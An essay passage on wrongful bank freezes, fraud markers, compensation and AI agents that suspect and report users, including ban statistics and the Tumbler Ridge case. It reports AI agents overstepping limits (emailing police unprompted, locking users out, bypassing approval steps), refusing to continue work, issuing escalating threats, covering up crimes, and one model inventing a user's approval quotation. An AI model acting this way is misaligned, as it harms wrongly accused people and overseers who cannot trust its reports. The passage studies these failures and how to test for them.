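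Some customers describe much longer waits. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, said in October 2026 that Bank of America had suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and that 18 months later he still couldn't get the money. He says this almost ruined the business, and he is suing for the money and for protections for other customers (Place, 2026, *Frozen or stolen?*). These are allegations, and there could be a lawful cause, such as a court order or somebody else's claim to the money. But if the only cause is the bank's own suspicion, a duty to keep a report secret wouldn't explain why the bank had neither returned the money nor asked a court to decide who should have it.

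Firms also worry that giving reasons will help fraudsters avoid detection. This justifies hiding thresholds and the list of warning signs, but not which payment is in question, because a fraudster already knows what he did. In guidance on recruitment software, the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* similarly says employers needn't reveal details that would let candidates "game the system", but should say how they use the tool and how accurate it is. The example bank could tell customers that about 93 in 100 people who receive its notice have done nothing wrong. This wouldn't help a fraudster, and it might make an innocent person less frightened.

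Sometimes even asking the customer a neutral question would damage a large investigation. An independent reviewer matters more in these cases, because the customer can't defend herself. British police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold notice of an automated decision for reasons like this, but only if a person genuinely reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Banks have no such duty to reconsider when they close an account over suspected crime, but Parliament could impose one.

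A secret review is a poor substitute for hearing from the customer, because the reviewer sees the bank's evidence but not her explanation, for example that a suspicious deposit came from selling a car. When the reason for secrecy ends, the bank should tell her what it suspected and let her answer.

### How often complaints succeed

Customers of British banks can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free. Its dedicated account-closure team can examine sensitive material about financial crime, and the Ombudsman can order a bank to reopen an account, according to the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023). In France, residents have a right to an account and to a quick appeal if a bank closes theirs.

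According to the same report, in the year to June 2023 the middle half of 34 firms suspended between 0.1% and 2.3% of their personal accounts and closed between 0.2% and 3.4%. The most common reasons were dormant accounts and concerns about financial crime, which means many closures harmed nobody. There seems to be no published figure for how many accounts banks restored after deciding they had been wrong.

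Complaints about all financial products give a rough idea of how often firms change their minds. British firms closed 1.72 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 55.5% of them, according to the FCA (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of its cases in the 2025–26 financial year, down from 34%, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. These figures include pet insurance and pensions, so the success rate for complaints about frozen accounts could be quite different.

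Firms received about 1.03 million complaints about current accounts in 2025, while the Ombudsman received 32,900 in 2025–26, roughly 3% as many. Some of the other customers had no need to go further, but some probably gave up. More than half of the Ombudsman's cases take three months or longer, which is a long wait for somebody without access to her wages.

A bank can't judge its detector by counting successful appeals. Suppose it wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts, and 50 customers appeal and win. The other 950 freezes are still errors, and they may affect the people least able to appeal, such as those in hospital. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should also check other customers it flagged for the same reason.

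### A marker that other firms can see

A wrong decision spreads when firms share it. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs a database in which members record people they believe have committed fraud. An entry for misusing an account normally lasts six years. In the United States, ChexSystems keeps reports of closed bank accounts for five years. Other banks may also refuse a customer who has an entry in either database.

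Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 1% of innocent applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one innocent person in 10 billion is refused by all five. If all five follow the same database, and it is wrong about 1% of innocent people, one in 100 is refused by all five. One firm's arbitrary refusal may do little harm, but Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the same error repeated across firms is a serious moral wrong, because it can exclude somebody from a basic part of life.

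Shared databases help stop a fraudster caught by one bank from moving to the next, but adding someone to one should require stronger evidence than a firm needs for its own precautions. Cifas requires its members to have clear, relevant and rigorous evidence, strong enough that they could confidently report the case to the police. A detector's flag or a customer's failure to answer a letter falls far short of that standard.

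Firms also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a second bank closes an account because of the first bank's marker and then adds its own, a third bank sees two accusations, although only one firm investigated. Each entry should record who investigated and whether it relies on another firm's entry.

Even routine checks can leave a record that affects customers later. The FCA found that some banks ran full credit searches on people who only needed a basic account. Other lenders could see those searches, which may have made it harder for those customers to borrow.

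When a firm corrects a marker, the copies need correcting too. Under the GDPR and its British version, a firm that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell everyone it shared the data with. A customer who disputes the accuracy of data can also ask the firm to restrict use of the data while it checks. Both duties have exceptions, including some for crime prevention. The firm should also give a cleared customer a letter saying that the accusation was wrong, which she can show to a landlord or a new bank.

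### Mistakes that stay in the training data

Blocking a customer can also stop the detector from learning that it was wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime only if a judge releases him. Banks have the same gap in their records of blocked payments, as Tocker explained in the paper from Meta.

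Suppose patients on a rare treatment attempt 100 large payments a year, all genuine, and the bank declines every one. If the bank records declined payments as fraud, the next model is trained on 100 false fraud labels and becomes more confident that such payments are fraudulent. If it leaves declined payments out of the data, the next model has no examples of such payments and must estimate their risk from other people's payments. Either way, the patients cannot change the model's estimate by attempting more genuine payments.

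The bank could let through a random one in 20 of the payments it would normally decline. That would release five of the patients' 100 payments, and all five would be genuine. If half of such payments were fraudulent, five genuine ones in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. When the bank trains its next model, it can count each released payment 20 times, so that the five stand for all 100.

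If the payments were £500 each and half were fraud, the test would cost £1,250 on average. Declining 100 genuine payments a year costs the patients £2,000, at £20 each. But the bank has to know which payments to group together. If it instead released one in 20 of all its 10,790 flagged payments, about 40 frauds would get through for every million payments, at a cost of £20,000, and perhaps hardly any of the released payments would come from the patients. A bank would probably release a smaller share, limit the test to small sums and refund any victims in full. It should not release a £40,000 transfer as a test, because the money may be somebody's savings.

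Phone calls and appeals give the bank some of the information that random releases do, but more cheaply. When a customer proves that a payment was hers, the bank should release the money and also correct the record used to train the model. These corrections cover only customers who respond, so the bank still needs some random releases to learn about the others.

### Compensation

Firms paid an average of £215 on the complaints they upheld in the second half of 2025. That may be fair for a day's trouble, but it is well below the £2,000 a frozen account cost an innocent customer in the earlier example. The Ombudsman's awards can cover actual losses, so it helps customers to keep evidence of bounced bills and late rent.

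Few people receive compensation if they have to claim it. By April 2026 HMRC had compensated 51 of the 14,156 eligible families whose child benefit it had stopped. Fines don't help the people harmed much either. Uber's fine, if it survives the appeal, will go to the state, so the drivers will have to claim their losses separately. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with the people MiDAS had accused, but only in 2022, about seven years after the worst of the false accusations.

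Automatic payments would reach more people. Under a scheme that Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, started in 2019, many British broadband customers get a fixed sum for each day a fault lasts beyond two working days. Once a bank had cleared a customer, it could likewise pay her a set amount for each day it had held her money past the deadline, and let her claim larger losses separately.

That condition gives the bank a reason not to clear a customer, because it must pay her if it does. Automatic payment therefore works only if the bank must either prove its case by the deadline or release the money, and if the customer can take a refusal to the Ombudsman.

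## AI agents that suspect customers and report them

Notices, deadlines and appeals help only if the firm knows it has accused somebody. An AI agent with an email account can accuse a customer before anyone at the firm has heard of the case. These agents are language models with access to tools such as email, payment systems or account controls, and firms have begun using them to investigate flagged customers. The companies that make the models also check their own users for signs of danger, and sometimes call the police.

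### How an agent differs from a scoring model

A bank that uses a scoring model chooses the threshold and can run the model on last year's payments to count the innocent customers it would have flagged. An agent instead reads whatever is in the file, such as emails, invoices and chat logs, and describes its suspicion in a paragraph of text. Nobody has set the level of suspicion at which it should act. It will give a probability if asked, but the figure means little until someone has compared many such figures with what turned out to be true.

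*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system whose agents investigate credit card fraud in about seven steps per case. Its developers ran 500 investigations and looked mainly at whether the agents recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently. Calibration was not a focus. Even if an agent accused nobody in 500 innocent cases, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is 6,000 people in every million innocent customers.

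An agent with the right tools can also act on its suspicion, for example by emailing the police or locking the account.

### A $2 fee and the FBI

In an early example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine and ordered stock by email from suppliers, whose replies another model wrote. Each model did this five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

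In its shortest run, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. It misread the rules, concluded that the business had failed and sent emails closing it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model treated the fee as theft. It wrote an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which never actually received it, reporting "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Then it refused to carry on and listed $24, or 12 days of fees, as stolen.

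A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The supplier had sent the goods, but the model had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. The model emailed the supplier every day, cut the deadline in its legal threats from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order.

In both runs, one early mistake made ordinary events look like evidence. Each new $2 charge seemed to strengthen the case for theft but added no information, much as three signs of night work can count three times against a night worker. Checking the stock again a few hours later would have resolved the question. These models are long out of date, and two episodes are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the episodes suggest testing whether any agent that works on a customer's file for days ever rechecks the fact its suspicion depends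 on.

### Tests of models that report wrongdoing

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, describes tests in simulated workplaces with serious wrongdoing, such as faked data in a drug trial. When testers gave the model tools and told it to take initiative or act boldly, it often locked users out of systems or emailed the police and journalists. *Claude 4 You*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the model might do the same to a user who had only tricked it into believing there was a crime. Anthropic also warned that such reports could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

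Later in 2025, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested agents on staged misconduct in a range of realistic settings and recorded whether the agents told outsiders without the user's knowledge. The rate varied widely between families of models. Telling the agent to act morally raised it substantially. Giving the agent a harder task, more tools or a detailed workflow lowered it. A sentence in a firm's instructions can therefore change how readily an agent reports people, much as changing a detector's threshold would, and the firm can't know the size of the effect without testing it.

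Testers still measure this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes about 4,100 test sessions per model, in which another AI model invents a situation and a judge model scores the behaviour. One score covers whistleblowing, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing", and another covers contacting third parties without the user's approval. Anthropic treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models, because they are averaged over all scenarios, including many with nothing to report. For the same reason, a bank can't use them to estimate how often an agent would report its customers.

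They also don't measure false accusations. A tester could measure these by writing each scenario twice, with an innocent explanation somewhere in the second version. In a drug-trial scenario, for example, the missing patients might have enrolled at another hospital. Suppose an agent reported 60% of the guilty versions and 3% of the innocent ones. If one case in 1,000 were really criminal, only about 2% of its reports would be right, even though it was 20 times as likely to report a guilty case as an innocent one.

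Some tests also leave it unclear what counts as good behaviour. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, checked whether agents would secretly report crimes to American or Chinese authorities, but never specified what the agent should have done. The 2026 paper examines the opposite failure, in which agents cover up fraud and violent crime for the company they work for. An agent that never reports anyone is still unsafe if it destroys the records of what happened.

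A middle course is for the agent to raise its concern and let a person decide what to do. In a simulation that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described in July, Claude found that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected the concern and told Claude to stop. Claude kept raising it and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. The lead researcher saw serious gaps in control and accountability, and a company might well dislike an assistant that advises its staff in this way. Still, the employee could check the facts before accusing anyone.

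Anyone who receives an agent's report needs to see the original records, because the agent's account of them may be wrong. Anthropic's September card includes a case from its own offices in which Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete some computing jobs and invented a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored, but a customer would find it very hard to rebut an invented quotation in a fraud file.

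### What companies tell their models about suspicion

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the company's final authority on Claude's intended character, lists assuming bad intent without good reason among the faults Claude should avoid. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different people had sent the same message and choosing the best single answer for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with it. This is the expected-cost rule, and it lets Claude refuse a request without judging the person who made it.

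The constitution is stricter about reporting. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else, but thinks that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would be serious, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. For now, it wants Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting, though Claude may still object or decline to help.

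OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, include the principle "Assume best intentions". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company also assumes the best of its users, but describes a separate system for finding exceptions. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag conversations, and trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which may lead the company to contact the police. Users who know only the polite assistant may not expect that another part of the company can treat them with suspicion.

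The Anthropic rule seems right for an agent checking a bank's customers, since the bank can give it an internal channel for its concerns. But if the bank is involved in the fraud, the report would go to the bank itself. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and in its September tests Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than an earlier model, Opus 5, to bypass steps that need human approval.

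### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's system for policing its users operates on a much larger scale than any test. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Two Anthropic reports (2025) give earlier counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
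| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The counts don't show which, and some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period.

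Neither of the last two columns shows how many banned users were innocent. The 0.37% would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. The 10.6% describes people who bothered to appeal, and they are more likely to be innocent than the rest. Many banned accounts probably belong to people who opened them in bulk and simply opened more. If reviewers never reinstated a rule-breaker, then

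wrongly banned users = reversals ÷ (share of them who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them won, Anthropic wrongly banned about 93,000 people, or 0.8% of everyone it banned. If only a tenth appealed and half of them won, it wrongly banned about 840,000, or 7.4%. Anthropic could narrow this range by having fresh reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If they found 26 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 1.6% and 3.6%.

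"Innocent" is also ambiguous here, because a customer can break a rule without doing harm. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban an account because its owner created it in a country where the service isn't available. Someone who signed up while travelling could lose the account this way, and a reviewer who upheld the ban would be applying the rule correctly. To appeal, the user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Users on consumer plans can still export their data, which removes one of the worst consequences of a mistaken closure.

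### Adults treated as minors

OpenAI estimates each ChatGPT user's age from signals such as the age of the account, the hours it is active and how its owner uses it. In 2025 OpenAI said that if it was unsure of someone's age, it would give them the version for under-18s. Users wrongly given that version can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises an OpenAI post of 30 October.

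The effect of treating users of uncertain age as minors depends on how many of them are adults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million of 100 million users are minors. A model that acted only on fairly confident predictions might place 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults in the teen version, which is 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults. Including the uncertain cases might raise those shares to 98% of minors and 15% of adults. That would protect 800,000 more minors and restrict 9 million more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor.

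That can be a fair exchange while the restriction is mild, because an adult who gets a more cautious answer about weapons loses little. But the consequences are growing. OpenAI said in its October post that it is working to apply its stricter limits on information that could be misused. These limits would apply to people it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. The post doesn't include the number of adults mistakenly given the under-18 version.

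Another drawback of the remedy is that the adult must give a selfie or an identity document to another company to correct a guess about their age. As with bank apps, a face scan may fail for people with facial differences, so they must be able to use a document instead. OpenAI will continue to classify adults who can use neither method as teenagers.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, including five children and a teacher at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" for that.

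O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then considered both a ban and a police referral. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. A statement quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, has "credible or imminent", which is a much easier test to meet. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a police referral.

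The requirement that danger be imminent made a referral unlikely, because careful reviewers can conclude that nothing is imminent when an attack is eight months away. The ban did little good. OpenAI cut off its own view of that account without telling anybody who could intervene, and the killer used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the killer's name.

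OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria some months before the letter, with advice from mental health and law enforcement experts. It no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it refers an account. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its automated thresholds. Since April, its published standard has been an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

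OpenAI says it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Bot Mutiny points out, the company didn't give their outcomes or a figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria have raised the number or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027. It is also working on making ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, and it may pause an account after several of these. A crime novelist could trigger a pause, though a pause is easier to undo than a ban.

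### How low should the threshold for calling the police be?

The law has largely settled this question for one crime. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the same period. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, which is strong evidence. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that judges uncatalogued images and can make mistakes. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father whom Google had reported after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

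With threats of violence, the evidence is usually only what somebody typed. In an invented example, a company has 500 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. Its detector flags 90 of the attackers and 0.01% of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. Under a strict standard, reviewers refer 45 of the flagged attackers and 200 of the other flagged users. Under a looser standard, they refer 72 attackers and 2,000 others.

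| | Strict standard | Loose standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers referred | 45 | 72 |
| Innocent people referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 18% | 3.5% |

Whether the loose standard is better depends mostly on the base rate of attackers, which nobody knows. The loose standard finds 27 more attackers and sends the police to 1,800 more innocent people. If the police stopped a quarter of the attackers they heard about, it would prevent about seven more attacks, one for every 270 or so additional innocent people. If each attack did £20 million of harm, the loose standard would be better unless a mistaken referral did at least £75,000 of harm to the person on average, which is a strong argument for it. But if only five of the 500 million users were preparing an attack, that threshold would fall to £3,750, and a frightening police visit could easily do more harm than that.

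Another argument for the loose standard is that the police may know things the company doesn't. If only 3.5% of referred customers are attackers, a police record of a recent threat could raise the probability for one customer to about 42%, assuming such threats are 20 times as common among attackers as among innocent people who get referred. The police can check their records without visiting anyone, so most innocent people need never know about the check, although their names may stay in a police file.

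One argument against a low threshold for reporting customers is that it would repeatedly flag the same groups of innocent people. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them, and they may describe these to a chatbot in detail because they can't bear to tell a person. Other users write thrillers or rage about a former boss. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI made a milder version of this point when it said, according to Edelson, that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people.

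Users would also learn to keep quiet. If people with violent thoughts stopped mentioning them to ChatGPT, the company would lose its warning, and ChatGPT couldn't direct them to help. Police who received ten useless referrals for every referral they get now might examine each one less carefully.

On balance, a company can defend a reporting threshold well below "imminent" if the first response is a check of police records or a call from someone with mental health training. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify a raid or an arrest. Since the company can't control what the police do, it should send them the conversation itself, state its doubts, and later ask what they found.

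A court may decide whether AI companies must report dangerous customers. In September 2026 British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging that the company should have warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a briefing on the case. The nearest precedent may be *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which made therapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. But a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI would be judging millions of strangers. If OpenAI had to pay for every attack it failed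 to report but not for mistaken referrals, its cheapest policy would be to report almost everyone its detector flagged.
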